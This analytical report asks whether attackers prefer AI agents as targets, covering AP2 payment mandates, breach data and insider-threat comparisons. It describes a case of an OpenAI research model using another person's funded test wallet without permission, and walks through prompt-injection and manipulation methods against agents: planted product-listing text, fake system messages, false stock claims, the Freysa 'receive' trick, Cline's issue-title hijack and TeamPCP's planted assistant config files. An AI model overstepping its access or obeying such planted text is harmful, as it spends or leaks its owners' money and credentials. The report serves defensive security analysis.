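Customers who don't know whether their prompts leaked have to assume they did. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told users of three of those models to treat any confidential information they had sent as exposed, look through their prompts and answers for keys and passwords, and revoke any they found. The 40-person firm would have to read everything its agent had sent, including the output of every tool.

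### What a count of exposed keys leaves out

Apiiro and Dragos measured different things. A search of public code finds text that looks like a secret, but some of it will be placeholders, test passwords or revoked keys. Researchers may not have permission to log in with a key, which is the surest way to check whether it still works. Even a working key may open very little, such as an empty test database. A key can also sit in public for months without being abused, although the honeypot results suggest that this is less likely for cloud credentials than their owners might expect.

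An alarm from a canary token shows that somebody used it, but not how many real keys were in the stolen prompts or how many of those worked. Dragos put a credential in every prompt, which ordinary customers don't do. The attackers also didn't need to know whether a prompt came from an agent or from a person in a chat window. In the October breach they copied everything that arrived, much like the intruders Ramnath describes, who try every credential they find.

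Both methods also miss some leaks. A search of GitHub can't find a key that has leaked only into a provider's logs, and a canary token triggers no alert if a careful thief reads the stolen prompt but never tries the key.

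## What changes when an agent can spend money?

Someone who steals customer records or cloud keys still has to sell them, use them or extort their owner. An agent that can make payments saves the attacker this work because, in Herley's terms, getting in and turning access into money become one step. The attacker who hid a new account number in the invoice had the money as soon as the 40-person firm's agent sent the payment order.

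The attacker still needs somewhere to receive the money. Bank fraud needs money mules, but anyone can create a crypto address without proving who they are. An attacker can also have the agent buy something easy to use or resell, such as gift cards or computing time.

### Four ways for an agent to pay

How much the victim loses depends partly on the payment method. The table gives the usual position, though contracts and national laws differ.

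| Method | Can the payer get the money back? | What limits the spending? | Who usually bears the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored card | Often, by disputing the charge | The credit limit and any lower cap on the card | The card issuer or the merchant, if the charge counts as unauthorised |
| Bank payment | Seldom, once the recipient has moved it | The balance and the bank's own limits | Often the payer, if the order carried valid credentials |
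| Crypto wallet | Only if the recipient returns it | The balance, or a lower limit built into the wallet | The wallet's owner |
| Metered service account | The provider may waive the bill | A prepaid balance or hard cap, if there is one | The customer, unless the provider waives the bill |

A metered account, such as one with a cloud provider or an AI company, charges for use. Many providers let customers set a budget, but often it only triggers a warning email and the spending continues.

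Legal protection often depends on whether the owner authorised the payment. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50, but it isn't clear how courts will treat a charge by an agent that had permission to use the card and was deceived about the seller. Businesses usually have less protection than consumers. British banks must reimburse many victims tricked into sending a bank payment, but the rule covers only consumers, charities and very small businesses, so a firm with 40 employees isn't covered.

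### How a purchase works under AP2

Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 to give everyone involved in a purchase proof of what the user approved. The proof consists of mandates, digitally signed records that nobody can alter without invalidating the signature. AP2 works with any payment method, so it doesn't change whether a payment is reversible.

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, set out the steps of a purchase under version 0.2, released in April 2026. If the user stays to approve the purchase, it goes as follows:

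1. The shopping agent finds a product and assembles a cart with the merchant.
2. The merchant signs the final checkout, which fixes the items and prices.
3. The agent asks the user's credential provider, in effect a digital wallet, which payment methods are available, and picks one.
4. A "trusted surface", a screen that must work without a language model, shows the user the purchase. The user's approval produces two signed mandates. The Checkout Mandate authorises this cart, and the Payment Mandate authorises payment for it.
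5. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token for this purchase. The card network may check the mandate too.
6. The merchant checks that the Checkout Mandate matches the checkout it signed. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to that checkout, then takes the money. Both return signed receipts.

Both mandates contain a hash of the merchant's checkout, a short code that changes if anyone alters the checkout. Someone who steals a Payment Mandate therefore can't use it for another cart, and if an agent raises the amount after the user has signed, the signature is no longer valid.

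The user can also leave before the agent has found anything to buy. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls this mode "Human Not Present". The user signs "open" mandates containing conditions, such as a maximum price or a list of permitted sellers. The agent later signs the final mandates with its key, and the merchant and credential provider check them against the conditions. The open mandates name the agent's key, so a thief can't use them without that key.

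Protection against using the same permission twice is weaker. The agent's ordinary software is supposed to wait for a rejection before signing another purchase under the same open mandate. According to AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations*, credential providers and networks "may" reject overlapping purchases, but they don't have to. If they accept them and the agent's ordinary software fails, a hijacked agent with permission to spend $50 could spend that amount several times.

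### Valid signatures on bad purchases

AP2's designers assume that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and tell implementers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. They rely on the conditions in the mandates to limit the damage. This is sensible, but it works only if somebody sets the conditions and the attacker can't influence them.

Aviv and colleagues showed how an attacker could get a user to authorize an overcharge. In their example, a user asks for a camera costing at most $50. The merchant's catalogue states that the purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom" and that the payee will be settled at checkout. The agent copies both claims into the open mandates that the user will sign, so they permit $80 and any payee. An AI component that should have flagged this lets it through because an earlier update had loosened its instructions. The user trusts the explanation and signs.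 The merchant then charges $80 for the camera, and every signature is valid.

The attack requires a badly maintained agent and a trusting user. Aviv and colleagues had to build the system they attacked because they found no complete public AP2 deployment to test. Their work and the other tests of AP2 show what could go wrong with the design, but not how often real shoppers lose money.

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested the earlier version with an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked the agent for basketball shoes and hid an instruction in one product's description. The agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, but never did so without the instruction. In another ten trials, they posed as a malicious user and asked for other customers' data, and the agent exposed some of it in two trials.

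A larger study of version 0.2 used Google's own sample software. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, put three kinds of text in product listings:

| What the planted text did | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Told the agent to look up another user's payment methods | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90% of 50 |
| Told the agent to change the cart, for example by adding an item | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% of 50 |
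| Falsely stated a fact that favoured a dearer product | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% of 90 |

AP2's signatures can't stop the payment lookup because it happens before there is a mandate to check. The lookup revealed only labels such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", which a thief can't use to pay for anything. The attack also reached its 90% success rate only after repeated rewording, up from 32% in the first round and 60% in the second. Google accepted the report as a bug of moderate severity.

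False facts are harder to defend against. A listing might claim that the cheaper product has been discontinued and replaced by the more expensive one. This claim contains no instruction for a model to ignore, and honest shops post similar notices every day. Such claims misled each of the 17 Google models in the study at least 23% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 41% of the time. They misled Claude Opus 5 in only 1.2% of cases, often because it checked with the merchant first or suggested another product. Google's consumer assistant rejected one such claim all eight times the researchers pasted it into the chat, but accepted it in all 12 trials where it read the claim on a web page.

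A seller who lies about stock gains only the difference in price, and the buyer still receives a real product. To take the whole payment, a criminal has to redirect it, which AP2 can prevent. When Louck and colleagues applied AP2's conditions to the attacks that had worked, a list of permitted payees blocked all 634 redirected payments, and a price ceiling blocked all 534 inflated prices. The ceiling did not block any of the 597 carts with an unwanted extra item, because the total hadn't changed.

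Google's sample agent for purchases that the user stays to approve sets neither condition and leaves the checking to the user. The 40-person firm knows its suppliers and could list them as payees, but a list wouldn't be useful for a shopping agent that may buy from any shop.

Louck and colleagues propose asking the user to confirm whenever the agent picks a product that is more expensive than the cheapest match. This caught all 68 manipulated purchases they tested. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate purchases of more expensive products where the user had set no budget, but none of the eight where the user had set one. Setting a budget would therefore spare users most of these interruptions, but it would also let a dishonest seller charge up to that amount without the user being asked to confirm.

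### Paying the wrong seller in a simulated market

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers tested manipulation in a market of agents. Customer agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and paid for an offer. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. A customer benefited only if the order included every item and amenity they wanted, so an agent that paid the wrong seller usually wasted the money.

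Some businesses tried to win orders dishonestly by claiming awards they hadn't won, making up reviews or warning of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Others planted instructions in their descriptions. The strongest of these imitated an emergency system message and said that rival restaurants were closed or under investigation for card fraud.

Microsoft reported large differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every tactic. Prompt injection led GPT-4o and two small open-weight models to send all their payments to the manipulative business. Even fake awards and reviews led the two small models to send it a larger share. All these models are now more than a year old, so the results are weak evidence of how current ones would do.

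In the experiment, the agents also tended to accept early offers, so a seller could gain an advantage without deceiving them, just by replying faster.

### What Visa and Mastercard offer

The two big card networks are building on tokenisation, which replaces a card number with a substitute that the network can restrict to a particular use. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that Mastercard wants shopping agents to pay with tokenised versions of cards that consumers have already chosen. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent system also records what the user authorised. Louck and colleagues point out that such a record helps settle disputes but doesn't prevent a bad purchase.

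Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production in October and expected that number to double within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). In November, Visa launched a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for agents, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026).

Tokens make a stolen card number less useful, but they don't protect against a deceived agent, because the token it presents is valid. Card payments come with an established way to dispute charges, while AP2 leaves disputes to others. In a dispute, the agent's signed record may hurt the user, because the merchant can use it to show that the user agreed to the purchase.

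Deception may also be hard to notice among ordinary mistakes. In a test Visa (2026) published in November, 22 models were used to shop for products such as televisions and laptops, and they failed 42.8% of the runs even though no one was attacking them. Someone whose agent often buys the wrong thing may not suspect that a seller caused the latest error. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that many shoppers are still wary of giving agents the final say.

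### Losses from agents' wallets

In March 2025, an attacker took 55.5 ether, worth about $106,000, from the wallet of AIXBT, an agent that posts about cryptocurrency on X. The developer said that the attacker had broken into the agent's control dashboard and queued commands there, so better resistance to prompt injection wouldn't have helped. The weak point was an ordinary login, but the theft still fits the claim that attackers go after working access.

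In November 2024, players of a game called Freysa paid for each message they sent to an AI agent that had instructions never to release its prize fund. After 481 failed attempts, one player won about $47,000 by telling the agent that its function for sending money was for receiving it. The organisers had invited people to try, so this was a contest rather than a theft, but the transfer was real and nobody could reverse it.

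An agent can also misuse a wallet without being attacked. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an OpenAI research model that needed to pay fees to test a trading app. When it couldn't get free tokens, it used someone else's funded wallet without permission. The tokens belonged to a test network and had little real value.

### How a spending limit caps the loss

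Suppose the 40-person firm's bank refuses to let the agent pay out more than $2,000 a day, and the firm takes three days to notice a hijacking. If D is the daily limit and T is the number of days until the firm stops the payments, the loss L satisfies

L ≤ D × T = $2,000 × 3 = $6,000.

Halving the detection time lowers the cap as much as halving the limit does. If nobody checks the payments until the accounts close after 30 days, the cap rises to $60,000.

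If a $2,000 daily limit resets at midnight, an attacker with three days of access could take $8,000, because three days can span four dates, for example from Monday evening to Thursday evening. A second payment key with its own limit would double the cap. The limit also has to be outside the agent's control. An attacker can try to get the model to ignore an instruction to spend no more than $2,000, but a limit enforced by the bank holds even against a thief who has copied the key, provided that the key can't be used to raise the limit.

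The cap covers only payments. It doesn't limit the harm from stolen customer records or sabotaged code, which the agent's other credentials still allow.

Even so, a low cap can make a mass attack far less profitable. In the earlier comparison with an administrator, the attacker had to target 51 agents to recover the $50,000 development cost. If each success brings in at most $6,000 instead of $100,000, the expected profit per attempt falls from $995 to $55, and the attacker has to target 910 agents. If only one agent in ten can pay, the expected profit falls to $1 and the attacker has to target 50,000.

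## Are attackers choosing agents in practice?

The calculations about agents, administrators and spending limits describe what a sensible attacker would do. There is now enough evidence from real attacks to compare with those calculations, though news reports about hackers and AI agents tend to mix together three kinds of attack.

Attacks involving AI agents fall into three groups: theft of credentials from an agent, an AI application or the company that runs it; hijacking of an agent; and AI-assisted attacks, in which the attacker uses an agent to steal ordinary credentials from ordinary computers. Only the first two can support the claim that attackers are turning to agents as targets, because AI-assisted attacks are aimed at ordinary computers.

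### Keys taken from AI products

Drift is a chatbot that talks to visitors on a company's website and records them as possible customers in Salesforce, which hosts customer databases. To do this, it holds an OAuth token for each client's Salesforce account. In August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy records from Salesforce accounts for about ten days. Google's investigators said that more than 700 organisations might have lost data. Palo Alto Networks, one of the victims, later forecast that agents would replace people as attackers' main target.

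The attackers got into the GitHub account of Salesloft, which owns Drift, and then into Drift's cloud environment, where they found the tokens, so they did not need to deceive the chatbot. Afterwards they searched the copied records for AWS keys and passwords that customers had typed into support requests.

The theft fits the argument about working access very well, but the argument about agents less well. The chatbot supplier held live access to hundreds of firms, but any program connected to that many Salesforce accounts would have held similar tokens, with or without a language model. In November 2025, attackers reached Salesforce customers' data by a similar route through Gainsight, whose software helps companies keep their existing customers. The attackers seem to have been looking for well-connected suppliers, whether or not they sold chatbots.

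Other thieves want to use the AI models themselves. Somebody used an API key belonging to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for three weeks at a cost of $600,000, or almost $29,000 a day. Techzine's *Google: hackers built an attack campaign in six hours using AI* reports that criminals resell stolen access to AI models at 40 to 60% below the retail price. At those discounts, $600,000 worth of use would sell for $240,000 to $360,000. The article also cites the security company Sysdig as saying that a victim's costs can exceed $100,000 a day.

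Those prices are enough to explain why thieves want AI keys. But such a key only lets them query a model. It doesn't give them access to the owner's mailbox or bank account, and a firm needs one whether it runs an agent or a simple chatbot.

Google's investigators have also seen attackers steal AI models and computing power. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes extortionists who took models, source code and prompts from technology, healthcare and media companies. One group stole drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare company and threatened to publish both. In April 2026, another attacker used an exposed GitHub token to rent powerful graphics processors at the victim's expense. None of these attackers is known to have used an agent's access.

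### What decoy servers have recorded

Attacks on AI gateways come closer to the claim that attackers choose agents, because a gateway holds working keys for many services. In November 2026, Amazon, which runs a network of decoy servers called MadPot, reported that attackers had used ARTEX, the AI hacking system that also appeared in the Dragos study, against two programs on the open internet: LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, and Dify, a platform for building AI applications. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* explains that the attackers wanted the keys these programs use to reach model providers and other services.

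The attackers in that campaign used AI, but they also chose AI applications as targets, so the campaign belongs with the thefts. The evidence comes from decoys, so it is good evidence of what the attackers were looking for but doesn't show how many real keys they got.

The security company Wiz has run similar decoys. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that attackers on Wiz's LiteLLM and MCP servers tried to run their own commands, steal credentials, mine cryptocurrency and inject prompts. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked*, also describes criminals who used AI gateways to mine cryptocurrency. Miners don't need a server's API keys, only processors and electricity that somebody else pays for, and a badly protected gateway provides these just as any other cloud server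 would.

The thief who emptied the honeypots run by hrbrmstr and Thorpe searched for AI keys by name, including environment files named after OpenAI and Anthropic. But the same search list covered ordinary AWS keys, and adding another file name takes almost no effort. The list is evidence that AI keys are worth taking, but only weak evidence that the thief preferred them to other keys.

### How TeamPCP adapted to coding assistants

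The best evidence that criminals are deliberately adapting to agents comes from the attacks of TeamPCP, a group that hides malicious code in software packages. In March 2026 it compromised LiteLLM. SiliconANGLE reports that it has since attacked the main public package registries, published malicious copies of MCP servers, and put malicious code into GitHub repositories that coding assistants download.

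Google compared TeamPCP's two main programs for stealing credentials in a statement to The Hacker News, which published *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). TeamPCP used the first, SANDCLOCK, in March and April to steal cloud and developer credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. In April it began using a successor, DUSTMAKER, which, unlike SANDCLOCK, contains techniques aimed at AI tools.

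DUSTMAKER puts files in hidden project folders that tools such as Claude Code and Cursor load automatically. According to Techzine, the settings in those files make the assistant run scripts without the developer noticing. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that TeamPCP has also written false descriptions for software packages so that assistants recommend malicious ones to developers.

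Part of TeamPCP's work is therefore hijacking. It is harder to tell how much of that hijacking depends on fooling a model, because some coding tools routinely run commands from a project's settings. A script placed there could run even if the model followed none of the planted instructions.

Some of the group's malware also begins with extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons. A security scanner built on a language model may refuse to read such a file and so miss the malicious code further down. This is prompt injection, but it doesn't hijack the scanner or give the attacker any of its access.

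TeamPCP sells what it steals or works with ransomware and extortion groups. DUSTMAKER also takes tokens from GitHub's build servers and uses them to publish malicious packages with a valid record of where they were built. Those tokens belong to machine identities, which existed long before coding agents, and are probably worth at least as much to TeamPCP as anything a coding assistant holds.

Still, the group added AI tools to its methods in only about a month. Allodi and colleagues' model predicts that attackers will be slow to take up new techniques because of the initial work involved. TeamPCP already had the malware and a way to get it onto developers' machines, so planting a few files for an assistant to read took little extra work. Other groups that attack developers are in the same position, but a gang that relies on phishing office workers would have to start almost from nothing.

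### Hijackings outside the laboratory

Cline is a popular open-source coding agent. Its developers had set up another AI agent to sort issues posted on the project's GitHub page. In February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan published a way to attack the sorting agent. An outsider could put instructions in an issue's title, get the agent to run commands, and then steal the credential Cline used to publish its software.

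Eight days later, somebody used a stolen publishing credential to release an unauthorised version of Cline. It stayed available for about eight hours, and people downloaded it roughly 4,000 times. The attacker appears to have followed the route Khan described. If so, they hijacked an agent in a real attack, not an authorised test, through the same opening used against GitHub's coding agents in *Comment and Control*.

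The unauthorised version installed OpenClaw, the open-source agent from Okta's tests, on each developer's machine. OpenClaw isn't malware, and nobody has shown that the attacker made any money. With the same access, the attacker could have installed a credential stealer on thousands of developers' computers instead.

In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software. The malware checked whether the developer's computer had a coding agent from Anthropic, Google or Amazon. If it found one, it started the agent with permission prompts switched off and prompted it to search the computer for cryptocurrency wallets and keys, which some of the agents refused to do.

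This was also a hijacking, and an early sign that attackers had noticed coding agents. But the malware was already running under the developer's account and could read the same files itself. The agent saved the attackers some programming but gave them no new access. By contrast, the stranger who wrote an issue title for Cline's agent had no access until the agent supplied it. Only cases like Cline's support the argument that attackers will target agents for the access those agents have.

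Sekoia, a security company, set up a decoy server running Flowise, a tool for building AI agents. An attacker stole the server's credentials and then tried to hijack the agent on it.

Google has also searched the web for planted instructions and found mostly pranks and experiments. This suggests that few criminals expect to make money from visiting agents yet, since those who did would have a reason to cover the web with such text, as they once did with links meant to fool search engines. But a web search can't find instructions in private emails, calendar invitations or customer forms. Those are better places to reach a business agent, because an attacker who writes to a company's mailbox for suppliers can pick the target instead of waiting for an agent with useful access to visit a public page.

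### Attackers who bring their own agents

In the most widely reported AI attack of autumn 2026, a criminal, probably after money, broke into an organisation's cloud account and built a system of several agents there, using an AI coding chatbot, a short prompt and a set of written instructions. The attacker did not steal from an agent or hijack one. In under six hours, the system collected thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations. ITPro reports that the agents scanned for weaknesses, fixed their own errors and switched between internet addresses without help. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's cloud account.

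The agents in this incident belonged to the attacker, and none of the published accounts describes the victims as agents. The incident therefore doesn't support Gerry's prediction, though headlines about agents stealing thousands of credentials make it sound as if it does. Some of the stolen credentials may have belonged to AI software, but that would be true of any large enough theft.

In September Google hadn't yet seen an attack that AI ran from beginning to end, but by 16 November it had. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that Google's researchers call exploit_agent. The system compares the code of widely used software before and after each security update, works out what flaw the update fixed, writes an attack and uses it on machines whose owners haven't installed the update. Data on the attackers' server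 pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

These attackers chose software with known flaws. Their agents may even make other people's agents less attractive as targets, because they make the main alternative, exploiting software flaws, easier. A criminal who can get working attacks on web servers from a model has less need to learn how to deceive one. Google counted 22 flaws in August 2026 that attackers had exploited before the software's maker knew of them, up from an average of 11 a month earlier in the year and eight a month in 2025. Google didn't attribute the whole rise to AI, and most of the hundreds of supposed exploits that appeared after one October update didn't work.

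Reports about ARTEX show how easily the categories get confused. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft* describes attackers using a tool derived from ARTEX to search for credentials and get into AWS accounts. "Hijacked" here means only that criminals used a product meant for authorised security testing; nobody took over a victim's agent. *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* (Ofonagoro, 2026) covers similar abuse that the security company Check Point documented. The same tool appears in Amazon's decoy records, where the targets were AI applications, so an attack can't be classified by the tool's name alone.

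The largest data set on criminals' use of AI comes from Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches what each user asked Claude to do with techniques in a standard catalogue of attacks.

Most of these 832 people wanted help preparing attacks. About 69% used Claude to develop tools, mainly malware, and nearly 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it to move between machines inside a network they had entered. The share of users Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from about a third in the first six months to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain part of the rise.

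The group with the highest score ran a spying campaign against governments and critical infrastructure in several countries, which Anthropic disrupted in 2025. The group connected Claude Code to ordinary hacking tools through MCP servers so that the agent could carry out an intrusion itself and decide what to do next.

Anthropic's data can't show whether attackers prefer agents, because it records what they did with Claude, not whose access they were after. The data is also limited to 832 accounts that Anthropic selected because it knew enough about them to classify their techniques. The accounts do show how common AI-assisted attacks have become, and such attacks dominate the public record because they are so common. Among attacks on AI systems themselves, thefts far outnumber hijackings. The few known hijackings by criminals mostly happened on developers' machines or in projects' automated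 build systems, where there are credentials to steal.

### How most breaches begin

The broadest source of background rates to compare with these cases is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and investigation firms. Leaving out breaches caused by mistakes or by insiders misusing their own access, the report found that attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of breaches, phishing in 16% and abuse of credentials in 13%.

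| Sector | Software flaw | Phishing | Credential abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sectors | 31% | 16% | 13% |
| Manufacturing | 38% | 13% | 11% |
| Education | 34% | 22% | 8% |
| Finance and insurance | 22% | 20% | 15% |
| Healthcare | 20% | 14% | 11% |

Credential abuse ranked first until this edition. It fell partly because Verizon now counts pretexting separately, at 6%, as TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* notes. In pretexting, the attacker invents a story to win the victim's trust, often by telephone, as the people who got into Twitter did.

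The figures set an upper limit on how important agents can have been as a source of stolen credentials. The breakdown covers 19,905 breaches, so about 2,600 of them began with credential abuse. Even if all of those had involved an agent's credentials, which is plainly not so, they would still be fewer than the breaches that began with the phishing of people.

Credential abuse is more common when later steps of an attack are counted too. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, which uses the same data, reports it in 39% of breaches. Intruders often enter through a software flaw and then collect keys to go further, and an agent's configuration file would be useful to them at that point. Such a breach is counted in the 31% that began with a software flaw, even if the intruder did most of the damage with an agent's key.

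Verizon's headline figures also don't show what share of the abused credentials belonged to machine identities, let alone agents. They group breaches by the attacker's method, so a stolen password and a key from an agent's configuration file both count as credential abuse.

ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports on a survey by Sophos, which sells security software and services. Among respondents who had suffered an identity-related breach, 40.6% blamed weak management of machine identities and 42.7% blamed human error, though they could give several causes. The 40.6% can't be read as a figure for agents, because it includes abandoned service accounts and keys left in source code, which were common problems before anyone had an agent.

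Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) finds that identity weaknesses played a part in almost 90% of the company's investigations, far more than Verizon's 13%. The figures are compatible because Verizon counts breaches that began with an abused credential, while Palo Alto Networks includes every case in which poor control of accounts or permissions helped the attacker at any stage. Palo Alto Networks also sells identity security, and its investigators see only the companies that hire them. The attackers were going after access, but the 90% figure doesn't show how much of that access belonged to agents.

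Verizon's data end in the autumn of 2025, before Cline, TeamPCP and most of the other attacks described here, when far fewer firms had given agents access to important systems. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that the data also come from before the surge in AI-assisted searches for software flaws, so that surge can't explain why flaws rose to first place. Verizon blames slow repairs. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those known to be under attack, down from 38% the year before, and the median repair took 43 days.

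Attackers can already use unpatched software flaws, often with an exploit somebody else has written, so agents would have to offer them more than that to become the preferred way in. But agents and gateways also run on software with flaws. If attackers break into a LiteLLM server through an unpatched bug and take its keys, the breach will appear under software flaws in statistics on how attackers first get in, even though they may have chosen the server for its keys.

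### What a preference would look like

If agents held a tenth of all working access and suffered a tenth of all attacks, attackers would have no preference. They would simply be hitting agents as often as they came across them. "Preferred" should mean that agents suffer more attacks per unit of access than other targets do. Let a be the share of attacks that go after agents and h the share of working access that agents hold. The strength of the preference is then

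R = [a ÷ (1 − a)] ÷ [h ÷ (1 − h)].

R is the rate of attacks per unit of access for agents, divided by the rate for everything else that holds access. It is 1 if attackers are indifferent and above 1 if they favour agents. If agents hold 10% of the access and suffer 25% of the attacks, R is 3. Firms are giving agents more access every month, so attacks on agents can double while R stays at 1, and a headline reporting that increase would not show that attackers prefer agents.

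Nobody has measured h, and it isn't obvious how to count it, since a key that can read one calendar and a key that can delete a company's databases each count as one credential. Weighting each credential by what an attacker could extract with it would be better, but companies that don't know what their agents can reach can't supply the weights.

Attacks are also hard to count, because some are much more likely to become public than others. Suppose attackers have no preference for agents and agents hold 10% of the access, so 10 of every 100 attacks are on agents. If all 10 make the news but only 30 of the other 90 do, a reader sees 40 attacks, a quarter of them on agents, and calculates an R of 3. In this example, the apparent preference comes entirely from what journalists and security companies choose to write about. They may favor attacks on AI because these are new and because several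 of the companies that publish them sell defenses against them.

Hijackings of agents may be undercounted, because they set off fewer alarms than thefts and can pass for an agent's ordinary mistakes. The small number of known hijackings is therefore weaker evidence that they are rare than a similar number would be for ransomware attacks, since a ransomware gang has to announce itself to get paid.

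The evidence also depends on what each source can observe. Anthropic sees people who misuse Claude, Verizon's contributors see breaches that somebody discovered and investigated, and decoy gateways record attacks on gateways. None of the decoy studies of AI software described here reports how many attacks an equally exposed and equally valuable ordinary server would have drawn over the same period.

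Decoys could provide that comparison. A researcher could place the same canary credentials on two sets of servers, one disguised as AI agents and the other as ordinary programs such as backup jobs, and make them equally easy to find and break into. If attackers went after the agents more often, that would show a preference that neither the growth in agents' access nor journalists' interest could explain. The experiment would measure only theft. Testing hijacking would also require working agents that read mail from strangers, and invented employees with the same access and the same volume of mail.

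## Are agents weaker than human insiders?

Security specialists use the term "insider threat" for the risk that trusted people pose to their own company, and Palo Alto Networks applied the idea to AI agents in a forecast. Whether agents are weaker insiders than people depends on how easily each can be fooled and how much damage follows.

### Does an agent count as an insider?

CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines insider threat by access, regardless of rank. The university's *Insider Threat or Insider Risk* (2020) describes it as the risk that an individual who has or had authorised access will use it in a way that harms the organisation, "either maliciously or unintentionally".

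An agent fits everything in this definition except the word "individual". The 40-person firm authorised its agent's access to the mailbox, the code, the cloud account and the payment service, and the agent could use any of them to harm the firm. SANS's *Decoding Insider Threat* quotes another CERT definition, which limits malicious insiders to employees, contractors and business partners. A firm can apply the usual precautions, such as background checks and exit interviews, to these people but not to software.

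The definition also separates hijacking an agent from stealing its key. A hijacked agent misuses access that the firm gave it, so it behaves like an insider. A thief who copies the agent's key and uses it from another computer is an outsider, even though the payment service may receive the same key in both cases.

Some human insiders are malicious, like the support staff who sold Coinbase's customer records. Others are deceived, like the Twitter employees who gave their passwords to a fake help desk, or simply careless. SpyCloud, which sells protection against stolen credentials, reports from Verizon's 2026 data that insiders were behind 12% of breaches. Among those who misused their access, 60% did so for convenience, for example by emailing work files to a personal account, and 33% for money.

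A hijacked agent most resembles a deceived employee. *Categories of Insider Threats*, from the American intelligence and security association INSA, calls someone who causes harm "without malicious intent" an unintentional insider. Agents also sometimes exceed their instructions with no attacker involved, as the OpenAI model did when it spent from a stranger's test wallet.

### How often employees fall for phishing

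The best figures on deceived employees come from a 2023 trial at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, which Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. The employer sent fake phishing emails to 19,789 staff in eight monthly rounds. It used ten versions of the email and set its mail filters to let them through. Employees failed if they clicked the link.

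How often employees clicked depended heavily on the message. A warning about an Outlook password got clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while a notice about the vacation policy got clicks from 30.8%. Overall, employees clicked on about one email in eight, and 56% of them clicked at least once during the trial.

The clicks were spread widely. Employees received about 7.5 of the emails each on average. If all of them had been equally likely to click, at the average rate of 12.7%, the share who clicked at least once would have been

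1 − (1 − 0.127)^7.5 ≈ 64%.

The actual share was only a little lower, so a small group of gullible people can't have caused most of the failures. An employer who dismissed everyone who clicked in the first month would have lost about a tenth of the staff and still employed many people who would click later.

Ho and colleagues found that phishing training barely helped employees. They randomly assigned employees to a control group or to one of four kinds of training, which appeared after an employee clicked a link in a simulated phishing email. On average, the trained groups fell for these emails 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds.

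### When people and agents face the same tricks

Several studies have compared people and agents on the same websites, but they tested dark patterns, page designs that manipulate users. For example, a shop might add insurance to an order by default and hide the box that removes it. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) built 600 tasks around such designs and took another 100 from real sites. In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) inserted dark patterns into live consumer websites and asked 29 people to shop on them. Most of the participants thought the dark patterns were part of the original sites.

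| Study | Pages | People misled | Agents misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuvin and colleagues | Built for the test | 31% | 60–79% |
| Cuvin and colleagues | Taken from real sites | 33% | 55–71% |
| Guo and colleagues | Live sites with added tricks | 33% | 32–38% |

Agents did about twice as badly as people in Cuvin and colleagues' study and about the same as people in Guo and colleagues' study. Both studies used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, so the choice of models probably isn't the main reason for the difference. The reason may be the pages they used. Cuvin and colleagues used an agent's performance to make their built pages harder, which may have made those pages especially hard for agents, although the gap was also large on real pages. Fake signs of popularity misled their agents at least 60% of the time, whereas Guo and colleagues' agents avoided such signs more than 90% of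 the time. Guo and colleagues' participants were also young, well educated and used to shopping online.

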